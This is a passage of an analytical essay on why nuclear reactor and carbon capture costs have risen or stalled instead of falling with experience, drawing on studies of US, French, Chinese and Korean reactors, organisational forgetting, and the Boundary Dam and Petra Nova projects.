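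The researchers attribute about 30% of the whole increase to research and development, which includes the new design, and about 30% to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. They attribute the remaining 40% or so to "worsening despite doing", their term for a decline in performance that experience failed to offset, from causes such as poor morale and missing tools. The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgement, because nobody recorded why a given crew poured concrete more slowly. The building's direct costs were also only 3–4% of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

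### Construction time, standard designs and size

In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) compared whole plants statistically to test some of the same explanations. Their 128 observations combined American reactors with pairs of French ones. They estimated overnight cost and construction time together because each can affect the other. A troubled plant takes longer to build, but a utility may also pay more to finish early. To isolate the effect of time, they used expected growth in electricity demand, which should influence how quickly a utility wants its reactor without directly changing what it costs to build.

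That assumption is questionable. *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a California Institute of Technology study that predates Three Mile Island, links cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers. Strong demand makes such bottlenecks more likely. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel partly address this problem by controlling for the number of reactors under construction.

Their main estimates, converted into percentages, are as follows.

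| Change, with the other factors held constant | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Construction takes 10% longer | Overnight cost 20% higher, or 11% once the model includes patents |
| Experience doubles with the same design and the same lead engineering firm | Cost about 8% lower |
| The utility acts as its own lead engineering firm | Cost about 23% lower |
| Reactor is 10% larger | Cost per kilowatt about 5% lower |
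| National stock of nuclear patents is 10% larger | Cost about 14% higher |

The two economists report that experience cut the cost of the second unit by 12.4%, but their coefficient implies a saving of about 8% for a doubling of experience. The saving appeared only when the same firm built the same design. Experience with other designs did not significantly reduce costs and was associated with longer construction times. This fits the American record in Eash-Gates and colleagues' data, where builders often used the same reactor model but had little else in common.

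Standardisation also shortened construction. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured it by squaring each design's share of the reactors under construction and adding up the squares. A country building a single design scores 1, and one building four designs in equal numbers scores 0.25. France averaged 0.47 and the United States 0.15. They estimate that moving from the American level to the French one shortens construction by about 17%. This is probably because suppliers can make the same parts repeatedly and regulators have fewer designs to review.

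Larger reactors can save money if nothing else changes, but an increase in size usually came with other changes. EDF's larger reactors were also new designs and took longer to build, so the result for size need not conflict with the rise in French costs.

The patent result is unusual because innovation tends to make most energy technologies cheaper. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that nuclear innovation mainly improved safety, which makes reactors better but also more expensive. This estimate is the hardest of theirs to interpret, because a country's stock of patents changes slowly and much else changed over the same decades.

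### The argument that regulation caused the escalation

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* criticises supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation significantly affected its cost. The strong version of the opposing view is that regulation caused the escalation. For that to be true, safety requirements must have multiplied while costs were rising, and they must have forced builders to do more work or to repeat it. This extra work must also explain most of the increase, so that costs would have stayed roughly flat without it. Anyone who wants to loosen the rules must also show that they bought too little safety for the money, which requires evidence about radiation and accidents as well as costs.

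The number of American safety guidelines grew from three in 1970 to 143 by 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, according to a count cited by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel. In 1975 The Harvard Crimson reported on a study by Irwin Bupp, Jean-Claude Derian and colleagues, who concluded that public concern about safety was the main cause of rising costs because it had forced delays and design changes.

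The accident brought more requirements. Regulators demanded fuller records showing that construction complied with safety standards, and companies set up quality-assurance programmes to produce them. One rule described by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the quality-assurance list to every structure, system and component "important to safety". Critics can fairly cite this rule as going further than it had to, because a guide that the commission's staff issued in 1983 identified no need for such a list. The commission also began stationing resident inspectors at construction sites during this period.

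There is good evidence that such requirements created work. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of material nuclear workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. The final edition of the government database, as quoted by Forsyth and colleagues, attributes most of the increase in capital cost to activities "related to meeting accountability type requirements", including reviews, inspections, testing and procedures. The coal plants are again a useful comparison, because they needed large construction sites but did not have a nuclear regulator.

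Costs rose most for plants that were under construction at the time of the accident. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites the finding of Lovering and her colleagues that these reactors had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Some of that gap would have opened anyway, since costs were already rising. With other factors held constant, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel find that the accident lengthened American construction by about 31%. Their two estimates of how delay affects cost imply that the delay raised overnight cost by between 34% and 69%, which is a very large effect for one event, though well below the 2.8-fold difference.

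### What regulation leaves unexplained

Overnight costs of French reactors rose by about two-thirds between the first and last series, although French rules were comparatively stable. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also find no significant effect of Three Mile Island on French construction times. Reactors can therefore become much more expensive without American-style regulation, which is evidence against the claim that regulation explains nearly all of the increase in costs.

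Regulation could still be the main cause in the United States, despite the French evidence. American overnight costs rose about sevenfold, and an increase like the French one would account for only about a quarter of that in proportional terms. Regulation could explain much of the rest, though other differences between the two countries would also have contributed, including America's many designs, inexperienced utilities and cost-plus contracts.

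Estimates of regulation's share of the cost increase are too low to support the strong version of the argument that regulation made reactors dearer, but they are also less reliable than they appear. Eash-Gates and colleagues' figure of about 30% covers only the direct cost of the containment building, and most of that increase came after 1987, when the great escalation in reactor costs had ended. It also counts regulation only where it interfered with work on site. They classed some slower work caused by stricter quality standards as research and development, so a broader definition of regulation would give a higher share, perhaps approaching 60% if safety was also the reason for all the design work. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 22% of their modelled overrun to the regulator, but they assume that regulators caused all the rework from unfinished designs, when utilities that started building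 before their drawings were ready were also partly responsible.

Differences between American plants are better evidence that management mattered. The Department of Energy's 1984 report gives survey results for large pressurised water reactors that were more than 60% complete in January 1983.

| | Best | Median | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost ($ per kW, 1983 dollars) | 1,399 | 1,933 | 2,614 |
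| Craft labour (hours per kW) | 14 | 25 | 31 |
| Engineering (hours per kW) | 1.8 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| Field supervision (hours per kW) | 1.7 | 9.6 | 14.8 |

The same federal regulator oversaw all these plants, yet the worst used almost nine times as many supervision hours per kilowatt as the best. Some of the best may have been further along in construction when the rules changed, but timing is unlikely to explain the whole range. Hope Creek and Catawba 2 both opened in 1986, yet Hope Creek cost about three times as much per kilowatt.

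In a 1984 report to Congress, Altman, Ankrum and Brach of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the root cause of major quality problems was the failure of some utility managements to control their projects. The commission had an obvious interest in blaming the utilities, but other evidence points the same way. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a survey from around 1980 in which craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor planning and workflow, such as overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews. At six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time. The commission's report also lists the proliferation of rules and the industry's overreaction to them among the practices that needed reform.

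More recent projects have had to redo work even when the rules had not changed. The construction trade magazine ENR reported that the regulator opened a special inspection at Vogtle 3 after finding that the builders needed to repair the conduits and trays that carry electrical cables. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* also links many of the excess costs to last-minute design changes made to suit conditions at a plant's site.

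Regulation was a major cause of rising reactor costs in the United States, and it did the most harm when requirements changed during construction. But well-run projects under the same regulator cost much less, and costs in France rose mostly for other reasons. Even a country that froze its rules could build expensive reactors if it kept changing the design or started construction before the drawings were finished.

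### Slow progress across the construction industry

Construction has not become more productive over time, as factories usually do, and this affects reactors along with everything else built on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that the amount of material installed per hour across the American construction industry fell by about 14% over their study period. If productivity stays flat while wages rise with those in the rest of the economy, site work becomes more expensive. If wages rose 1% a year faster than inflation, the real labour cost of an identical building would rise by 49% in 40 years.

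This background trend explains only a small part of the nuclear increase. A 14% fall in output per hour means the same job takes 16% more hours. Labour made up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical American reactor in 1987, so the extra hours would raise the total by about 11%. Nuclear productivity fell five to six times as fast as the industry average. *Cost escalation in nuclear power* had already found that, from the early 1960s on, reactor costs rose faster than the general construction price index.

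The builders of the AP1000 tried to reduce work on site by moving some of it into factories. They used prefabricated steel modules, which crews filled with concrete, so that they would need less formwork and fewer reinforcing bars. ENR's *Witness to the Origins of a Huge Nuclear Construction Flop* describes a 2010 audit that led to a halt in critical work at the company making the modules. Crews still had to weld the finished modules together and add pipes and cables. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, they installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

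Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that automating more of the site work could cut the cost of a containment building by 34% from its 2017 level, and that stronger steel and concrete could cut it by 37%. Neither would bring the cost back to its 1976 level, mainly because the newer design has two separate shells.

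## Standard designs, steady building and local suppliers: where reactor costs stopped rising

Chinese utilities have built reactors for two decades without the cost increases seen in the United States and France. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses plant-level construction costs to compare overnight costs in the three countries. It reports that costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. The French Court of Auditors' figures show a smaller increase for France, of about two-thirds.

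China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and more than 30 under construction, and its government has approved about ten a year since 2022. Chinese builders typically take five or six years to build a reactor, while French and American builders take roughly twice as long. If experience itself made reactors more expensive, costs should have risen in China too.

The Chinese record is weaker evidence that costs fall with experience. A line drawn from the first reactor to the 58th gives a learning rate of about 11%, but nearly all of the fall came early, and later doublings brought almost no further savings. Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse*, puts the steep fall in the 2000s and the plateau in the 2010s, slightly later than the joint article does. He concludes that savings were largely limited to the first several units, which contradicts predictions in engineering studies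 that costs will keep falling over a run of 10–15 reactors.

### What replacing imports can do

Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to "indigenisation", which meant replacing foreign equipment and labour with Chinese equipment and labour. Until 2005, utilities imported reactors while Chinese firms did the building work and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese factories moved on to safety-critical equipment such as reactor cores, and utilities built about 30 reactors of two domestic types. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the government wanted safer designs. Chinese companies worked on these with French and American partners and also developed a design of their own.

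The researchers plotted each plant's overnight cost against its domestic content, the share of contract value that went to Chinese firms. Plants with more domestic content tended to cost less per watt. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as the imports they replaced.

A country can make this saving only once, however many reactors it builds. Suppose every imported item costs twice as much as its Chinese equivalent, and a plant made entirely of imports costs 100. Replacing half the items cuts the cost to 75, and replacing all of them cuts it to 50. Liu finds that costs appear to level off once domestic content passes 75%. At that point, halving the price of everything still imported would save only another 12.5%.

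The fitted line does not prove that Chinese suppliers caused the fall, because domestic content rose in the same years that builders gained experience and utilities began to put four or six reactors on a site instead of two. Later plants with less domestic content were probably among the first to use a foreign design, which would have made them expensive anyway. Liu lists wages, the scale of the supply chain, financing and subsidies as possible reasons why Chinese parts are cheaper, but says the available data cannot separate them.

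Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, guaranteed electricity tariffs and cheap loans to state-owned companies. Stable rules would have spared builders the rework that was so costly in America. Cheap loans reduce the owner's total cost, but they cannot directly explain a fall in overnight cost, which excludes interest.

### Looking for learning in Chinese reactors

In his Harvard University talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu describes several attempts to find learning in the Chinese data. He found no statistically significant learning rate for the CNP, one of the two main domestic reactor types. Costs fell for the other, the more standardised CPR, but domestic content rose and sites grew larger at the same time, so he could not say how much of the fall was due to learning.

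Construction times are public and more reliable than cost figures, so Liu also tested whether experienced firms built faster. They did in the structural phase, when crews put up the buildings. In the next phase, when other firms install the equipment, the more experienced installers took longer. Liu argues that this is because the buildings are much the same from one plant to the next, while the equipment differs between models and has become more complex.

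He found no significant difference in construction time between the first and second reactors of a pair. The second could still have cost less, but he could not test this because he had only a total cost for each pair and assigned both reactors the same cost.

Liu's conclusion that there is no historical evidence of learning in nuclear construction in China, France or the United States is too strong. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated a saving of about 8% per doubling when the same firm repeated the same design, and the larger French reactors became cheaper after the first pair of a type. Some learning could also be hidden in China's flat costs, because utilities moved to safer and more complex designs over the same period. Liu reports that the newest designs have pushed costs up again.

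Chinese builders' experience seems to lower costs less abroad than at home. China's domestic third-generation reactor costs about $2 per watt in China and about twice that in Pakistan, the only country to which China has exported its nuclear technology. A forecaster who counts cumulative world production would treat a reactor in Pakistan as the next unit in the Chinese series. The higher cost there suggests that much of China's advantage lies in its suppliers, crews and institutions.

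### How far to trust the Chinese figures

No independent auditor has checked these costs. Liu took them from news reports, industry publications, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that companies file before building and operating a plant. An assessment filed before construction gives the planned investment, which may be too low. At Taishan, where a Chinese utility built two reactors of a French design, the final cost was about 70% above the first estimate. Liu tried to use final costs instead.

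Most sources give total investment including interest. Liu removed the interest by assuming a rate of 3.5% for every plant, because state-owned nuclear companies usually borrow at 3–4%. If the rate for an early plant built over six years was actually 7%, this method would overstate its overnight cost by about 11%. An error of that size would exaggerate the decline but could not account for costs falling by half.

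Exchange rates are a bigger problem. A reactor that costs $2 per watt in China and one that costs $15 in Georgia differ partly because Chinese wages and materials are cheaper in dollars, so the ratio does not measure how efficiently each crew worked. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing countries directly. Trends within one country are safer, but currencies can distort them too. The early Chinese plants bought much of their equipment abroad, and a weaker yuan would have raised their cost in yuan even if the work stayed the same.

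### South Korea

South Korea followed a similar strategy and may have done better. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported that its overnight costs halved. Over some 25 reactors, that is equivalent to a learning rate of about 14%.

That figure depends on unverified cost data from the Korean nuclear utility. Liu believes that South Korea's experience resembled China's, but he does not read Korean and could not validate the data. He is more confident about construction times, which stayed short and fairly stable in South Korea, as they did in China and Japan. Short construction times make it less likely that a large cost increase was hidden, but they are not evidence that costs fell.

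Central support and fast construction are not enough to make reactors cheaper. Japan's government also supported nuclear power for decades, and its builders were quick, yet Lovering counted it among the countries where costs had risen. Liu sees the same levelling-off above 75% domestic content in South Korea as in China. If so, part of the Korean cost decline was also a one-off saving.

A low construction cost may also reflect weak quality control. In 2012 and 2013 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and several reactors had to shut down while crews replaced cables. The original construction cost would not include the repairs or the lost output.

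### How experience decays

China and South Korea kept building reactors, while Western countries mostly stopped after the 1990s. An industry can lose experience during a long pause as workers leave, crews disband and suppliers turn to other products. This is called organisational forgetting.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured forgetting using records from Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built from 1970 to 1984. Earlier studies had mostly used military aircraft, which factories made at a steady pace. Steady output hides forgetting, because the same data might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with some. TriStar output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year, and Lockheed had recorded the direct labour for each of the 250 aircraft.

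At first the hours fell much as Wright would have expected. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at aircraft 181, in March 1980. Benkard considered other explanations for the rise. A strike in late 1977 came when Lockheed was already building few aircraft, and more than two years before the second peak. Keeping idle workers on the payroll would have raised hours per aircraft when output was lowest, but the peak came when output was high.

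Benkard then replaced cumulative output in the experience curve with a stock of experience that shrinks every month:

E(t) = 0.96 × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

where E(t) is experience in month t and q(t − 1) is the number of aircraft completed in the month before. The data determined the figure of 0.96. Over twelve months it compounds to 0.61, so Lockheed lost 39% of its accumulated experience each year and had to replace it by building more aircraft. Allowing for decay reduced the model's squared errors by more than three-quarters.

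Lockheed's union contract let senior employees move into vacant jobs and displace junior ones during layoffs, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar positions. Experience in a job could be lost this way even if no worker forgot anything.

A change of model also set the company back. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the TriStar 500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Only about 70% of the experience with earlier TriStars carried over to it, although the same plants built both. Benkard treats this as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

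The learning rate in this model is 35–40% for each doubling of the remaining experience. At that rate, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by roughly 40%. Switching to the new aircraft model would raise it by 25–30%, even without a pause.

The model also implies that steady production eventually stops reducing costs. If a factory completes the same number of aircraft every month, its experience grows until the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. With 4% lost each month, that happens when experience reaches 25 months' worth of output. Labour per aircraft then stays constant, even though cumulative production keeps growing. Costs in a reactor programme that starts a similar number of plants each year could level off for the same reason, though Liu's results suggest that there was little learning to lose in China.

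### Building again after a long pause

If reactor builders forgot as fast as Lockheed, they would keep less than 1% of their experience after ten idle years. They may forget more slowly, since engineering firms keep drawings and maintain existing plants, but the pauses in construction were long. After 1991, France started no reactor until Flamanville 3, and after 1988, Britain started none until Hinkley Point C. Before Vogtle 3 and 4, American utilities had completed no reactor ordered after 1973.

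| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Flamanville 3 | Hinkley Point C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First budget | about $14 billion | €3.2 billion | £18 billion |
| Final or latest cost | about $35 billion | over €23 billion | £35 billion (2015 prices) |
| Planned opening | 2016 and 2017 | 2012 | 2025 |
| Actual or expected opening | 2023 and 2024 | 2024 | 2030 (Unit 1) |
| Years from first concrete to opening | about 10 each | 17 | 11–12 (Unit 1) |

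The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia chose Westinghouse's new AP1000 reactor, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. Liu puts the plant's cost at more than $15 per watt, compared with $4–10 for American reactors of the late 1980s, in 2020 dollars. Dividing the owners' total bill, including financing, by the plant's capacity gives a similar figure. The $15 is therefore probably not an overnight cost, which would exclude financing. If so, the increase since the 1980s is smaller than it looks.

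Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is a European pressurised water reactor (EPR). EDF expected to build it in 54 months, according to *French Lessons*, a commentary from ITIF, an American technology-policy institute. The National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, says that the French and Finnish EPRs cost four times their original estimates. The table's figures imply a sevenfold increase for Flamanville because the €23 billion includes interest and is in later prices. The reactor has reached full power, according to EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026). Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that in September 2026 EDF was preparing to shut the reactor for almost a year to carry out its first full inspection and replace the lid of the reactor vessel.

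Hinkley Point C, in south-west England, will have two EPRs. Construction of the first began in December 2018 and of the second a year later, according to Nuclear Engineering International. EDF raised its cost estimate to £31–34 billion in 2024 and to £35 billion in February 2026, both in 2015 prices, and expects a further year's delay to add £1 billion. The Financial Times estimates the cost at almost £49 billion in today's money, according to Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment*.

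EPRs were already under construction in Finland, France and China when work began at Hinkley, but British licensing required significant changes to the design. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*, from the industry's trade body, calls the plant in effect "the first-of-a-kind UK EPR". The project also had a new workforce.

Forgetting and new designs affected all three projects at once, so their effects are hard to separate. China offers a rough comparison, because it built two EPRs at Taishan while its nuclear industry was busy. Each reactor was five years late, according to the National Audit Office, and Taishan overran its first estimate by about 70%. The French and Finnish EPRs were more than a decade late and cost four times their original estimates. An unfamiliar design evidently caused serious trouble even for experienced builders. The much larger overruns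 in Europe are consistent with forgetting, though the Chinese builders also paid lower wages and started later, which let them learn from European mistakes.

ITIF concludes that without a steady stream of orders, labour training has to start from scratch each time. But steady orders help only if the design stays the same. France is planning six reactors of a revised design, the EPR2, and ITIF warns that settling on a design for many reactors before anyone has built the first could be costly.

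### From the first unit to the second

Second units at the same site give the best available evidence of renewed learning in the West. The crews are already there, and the design has hardly changed. EDF says Unit 2 at Hinkley is progressing 20–30% faster than Unit 1. Morby (2026), in *Hinkley reactor 2 milestone hit 30% faster than Unit 1*, gives one example of how. Crews used a large temporary lifting system to install the first reactor vessel, but brought the second in through a specially designed hatch and lifted it with the building's own crane.

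EDF also reports that 30% fewer people completed 40% more civil construction work on Unit 2 than on Unit 1, according to PoliticsHome's *Big Carl lifts dome onto Hinkley Point C's second reactor*. Taken at face value, that means output per worker doubled. But factories now prefabricate almost 60% of the structures, so some of the work has moved to factory workers, whom the comparison may leave out. EDF has not published separate costs for the two units, and faster work does not show how much cheaper Unit 2 will be.

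The progress at Hinkley has come mainly in structural work, where Liu found learning in China. Installing pipes, cables and other equipment, where he found the opposite, caused the latest delay to Unit 1. Crews doubled the pace of this work in late 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. EDF's chief executive, Bernard Fontana, said when presenting the *2026 Half-year results* (2026) that they now have to double it again to keep to the schedule.

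Evidence from Vogtle is mixed. Officials at the U.S. Department of Energy have said that Unit 4 was considerably cheaper to build than Unit 3, but the owners' headline cost covers both units. Unit 4 was no faster to build, since crews poured its first concrete eight months after Unit 3's and it opened nine months after Unit 3.

Sizewell C, on England's east coast, will be a larger test. About 85% of its above-ground design copies Hinkley's, and many of Hinkley's contractors will move there. Some of the expected savings come from dropping unnecessary steps. The makers of turbine-hall equipment for Hinkley's first unit had to stop for inspection at about 35,000 points, and EDF expects 1,000 for Sizewell C. The new project has also paid Hinkley £1.6 billion for its expertise and for the benefits of being second. That payment moves some of the cost of learning from one plant to the other without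 reducing the total.

Sizewell C's baseline estimate is £38.2 billion in 2024–25 prices, 22% below the lowest current estimate for Hinkley. The project would double Britain's EPRs from two to four, so this implies a learning rate of 22%, about the same as for solar modules. *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, calls it "highly likely" that costs will rise above the baseline. The government and investors have agreed to fund up to £47.7 billion. At that cost, the saving over Hinkley would be about 3%.

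## Carbon capture: costs that have not fallen

Carbon capture has a more limited record than nuclear power. Companies have separated carbon dioxide and pumped it underground for decades, mostly to extract more oil from ageing fields, but the cost per tonne has not clearly fallen, so this is a case of stalled learning.

Costs can look flat for different reasons, and each calls for a different forecast. Companies may have gained experience without reducing costs, in which case building more plants will probably not lower them. The industry may also have grown too little for any savings to be visible. Even a 20% learning rate is easy to miss after a single doubling of cumulative capacity when every project is different.

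Or costs may have fallen while estimates became more realistic. Suppose engineers estimate that a plant will capture carbon dioxide for $60 per tonne when the true cost is $100. Twenty years later the true cost is $80, and they estimate it correctly. The published estimate has risen by a third, although the true cost has fallen by a fifth.

### Forty years of cost data

Bacilieri, Black and Way (2023), in *Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways*, reviewed cost data from the past 40 years and found no evidence of learning in capture, transport or storage. In the Oxford Smith School's press release *Heavy dependence on Carbon Capture and Storage 'highly economically damaging'* (2023), Way argued that hopes that costs would fall as they had for solar panels and batteries "appear misplaced". He said experience had not lowered costs, even though every part of the process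 had been in use for decades.

The data for power stations cannot show that, because they are mostly estimates for plants that nobody built. The first commercial-scale coal plant with CCS opened in October 2014, so every cost figure for such a plant was a projection for about three-quarters of the 40 years. NRG's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Facility*, a page from an American power company, counts only three utility-scale capture facilities on power plants worldwide. Going from one plant to three is about 1.6 doublings, far too few to fit an experience curve.

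The wider industry has grown slowly too. The amount of carbon dioxide that companies capture and store each year roughly doubled in a decade, to 49 million tonnes, according to the Oxford Smith School. If total experience grew in proportion, it also doubled only once. With so little growth, the choice of inflation index alone could hide a learning rate like offshore wind's 8%. But a rate like solar's should have been visible over the full 40 years, at least in the pipelines, wells and gas-processing plants that companies were building.

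The evidence is therefore strong enough that plans should not assume costs will fall as they did for solar. But capture has been tried on too few power plants to show that it cannot become cheaper there.

### The dispute over how much to build

Bacilieri and his colleagues also compared two groups of scenarios in which the world reaches net zero emissions around 2050. In one group, CCS captures the equivalent of about a tenth of today's emissions, and in the other about half. They calculated that the high-CCS route would cost at least $30 trillion more between 2021 and 2050, or about a trillion dollars a year.

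Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, accepted the finding about past costs and called it important. In his reply, *Note on “Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS pathways”* (2023), he said it should prompt people to ask why policies had failed to reduce the cost of CCS. He disputed what the study implied about how much CCS to build. Its low-CCS and high-CCS pathways averaged about 4 billion and 20 billion tonnes a year in 2050, and Allen thought that presenting only these extremes made any amount above the lower figure look ruinously expensive. When he plotted the individual scenarios, he saw no link between the amount of CCS and the cost of energy up to about 10 billion tonnes a year. He attributed cost differences below that level mainly to how much energy people used.

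Bacilieri, Black and Way (2023), in *Note on "Note on 'Assessing the relative costs of high-CCS and low-CCS'"*, replied that their method could not support Allen's claim. They had deliberately set CCS costs far below today's so that the $30 trillion gap would be a minimum. At those costs, a moderate amount of CCS barely changes a scenario's total cost, and other differences between scenarios can outweigh it. To show this, they doubled and then tripled the assumed price of liquid biofuel made with CCS. The high-CCS scenarios remained clearly more expensive than the low-CCS ones, but the costs of the scenarios in between shifted relative to both.

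Their answer addresses Allen's 10 billion tonnes, which might be right but cannot be confirmed from these numbers. It does not address his complaint about presentation, because a study that cannot be used to judge moderate amounts of CCS gives no reason to reject them. Even the low-CCS scenarios need roughly a hundred times today's capacity, and both Allen and his critics want governments to expand CCS quickly, although Bacilieri and colleagues would reserve it for essential uses.

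### Boundary Dam

Boundary Dam, in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, was the first commercial-scale coal plant with CCS. The provincial utility, SaskPower, fitted the equipment to one ageing 150-megawatt unit. Exhaust gas first passes through a solvent that removes sulphur dioxide. It then enters a tower where an amine compound absorbs the carbon dioxide. Heating the amine in another vessel releases the carbon dioxide, and the amine returns to the tower. Most of the carbon dioxide goes by pipeline to a nearby oil field.

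The project cost 1.5 billion Canadian dollars (CAD). About 60% of that paid for the capture plant, and most of the rest paid for refurbishing the power unit. The capture plant exceeded its initial estimate by only 4%, according to the International CCS Knowledge Centre's *A Decade of CCS* (2025). The centre is not a neutral source, because SaskPower and the mining company BHP founded it to promote the technology, but a 4% overrun is far smaller than those of the recent Western reactors.

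Boundary Dam's problems began after it opened, when it captured less carbon dioxide than planned. SaskPower designed the plant to capture a million tonnes a year, or 90% of the unit's emissions. By August 2025, after almost 11 years, it had captured a little over 7 million tonnes, an average of about 0.65 million a year. Schlissel and Kalegha (2024), in *Carbon Capture at Boundary Dam 3 still an underperforming failure*, put its long-run capture rate through the end of 2023 at 57%. They work for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group critical of CCS.

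The Knowledge Centre instead reports a capture efficiency of more than 90%. Both figures can be correct, because the higher one covers only the gas that operators sent to the capture unit during normal running. It leaves out start-ups, shutdowns and gas that went straight up the old chimney. The lower figure matters more for cost. The capture plant cost about CAD 900 per tonne of planned annual capture, but about CAD 1,400 per tonne it has actually captured in an average year.

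Some of the shortfall came from problems that a longer trial might have exposed. SaskPower had tested capture solvents for three months in a pilot unit one seven-thousandth the size of the final plant, focusing on how much energy they needed. Damage to the amine solvent from impurities in the exhaust can take months to show, and SaskPower learned too late how severe it would be. Particles also clogged equipment, heat exchangers performed poorly, and a compressor motor failure in 2021 caused a long outage.

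SaskPower responded by improving the dust filter, installing spare heat exchangers so that staff could clean one while another ran, and replacing a concrete storage tank with a double-walled steel one. Much of what the operators learned was that the plant needed equipment its designers had left out. Anyone who builds another plant will have to pay for that equipment from the start, so such experience lowers the cost per tonne only if the gain in reliability outweighs the extra capital cost.

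### The second plant that SaskPower did not build

The International CCS Knowledge Centre's *The Shand CCS Feasibility Study* (2018) forecast that a second capture plant, at the nearby Shand power station, would need 67% less capital per tonne than Boundary Dam and would capture carbon dioxide for US$45 a tonne. *Why the Cost of Carbon Capture and Storage Remains Persistently High*, from the Canadian environmental think tank IISD, gives CAD 100–120 a tonne as the lowest estimate for Boundary Dam, about twice the Shand forecast after converting the currency.

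Learning alone could hardly account for such a large saving. Shand would have captured 2 million tonnes a year, raising total capacity from 1 million to 3 million. If the entire 67% came from experience, the learning rate would be about 50%, more than double that of solar modules. The study also attributes the saving to a larger plant, more factory-built modules and closer integration with the power station. By a common rule of thumb in chemical engineering, doubling the size of a plant raises its cost by only about half, so even without learning, the cost per tonne would fall by 24%.

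The projected saving at Shand also depends on the baseline. *Report claims decreases in costs for CCS facility*, from the local news site DiscoverEstevan, gives Shand's capital cost as $986 million. If those are Canadian dollars, the plant would cost CAD 493 per tonne of annual capacity. That is 67% below Boundary Dam if Boundary Dam's figure is the full CAD 1.5 billion, which includes refurbishing the old power unit, but only about 45% below the cost of the capture plant alone. Part of the projected saving may reflect a newer power station that needed less work.

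The forecast was also preliminary. The International CCS Knowledge Centre's *Cost of capturing CO2 drops 67% for next carbon capture plant* describes it as a class 4 estimate, which cost engineers use for feasibility studies, before most of the design work is done. Final costs can easily be 20–50% higher, and estimates for pioneering plants tend to grow more than most. The study projected that Shand could open as early as 2024, but SaskPower had no plans to build it, and it did not open that year.

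Another Canadian company, Capital Power, completed a detailed engineering study for capture at its gas-fired Genesee plant in Alberta, then stopped work in May 2024 because the project was not economic. *Genesee CCS*, from the provincial funding agency Emissions Reduction Alberta, notes that carbon dioxide makes up only 3–4% of the exhaust from gas plants, compared with 10–20% for some other sources, such as coal and cement plants. Separating a more dilute gas takes more equipment per tonne, so experience at Boundary Dam only partly applied to Genesee.

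### Petra Nova

Petra Nova, near Houston, opened at the end of 2016 and captures carbon dioxide from part of the exhaust of a coal-fired unit. The owners spent about $1 billion, including their share of a pipeline and improvements to the oil field that receives the carbon dioxide. About 60% went on the capture plant and a gas-fired plant that supplies it with steam and electricity. The owners finished the project on time and on budget, according to Petra Nova Parish Holdings' final report to the U.S. Department of Energy, *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020).

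Petra Nova's capture equipment came from Mitsubishi, which already had a 25-megawatt unit running on a coal plant in Alabama. Petra Nova's 240-megawatt unit was roughly ten times larger, a far smaller increase than at Boundary Dam, and this seems to have helped. Over three years the plant removed 92.4% of the carbon dioxide from the gas it treated, and faults in the capture unit itself caused only 104 days of outage. IEAGHG's *Final Scientific/Technical Report* (2020), a summary from an international research programme on carbon capture, puts this at 91% availability. Mature pollution-control systems typically reach 95%.

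The rest of the system was less reliable. The trade publication Hart Energy counted outages on 367 days in the first three years, and the capture unit caused little more than a quarter of them. The gas-fired plant caused outages on another 88 days. Operators also had to cut back capture when the coal unit, the pipeline or the oil field had problems, and when Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017. Petra Nova captured 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in three years, which was 69% of what it could have captured at full output and below the owners' target of 85%.

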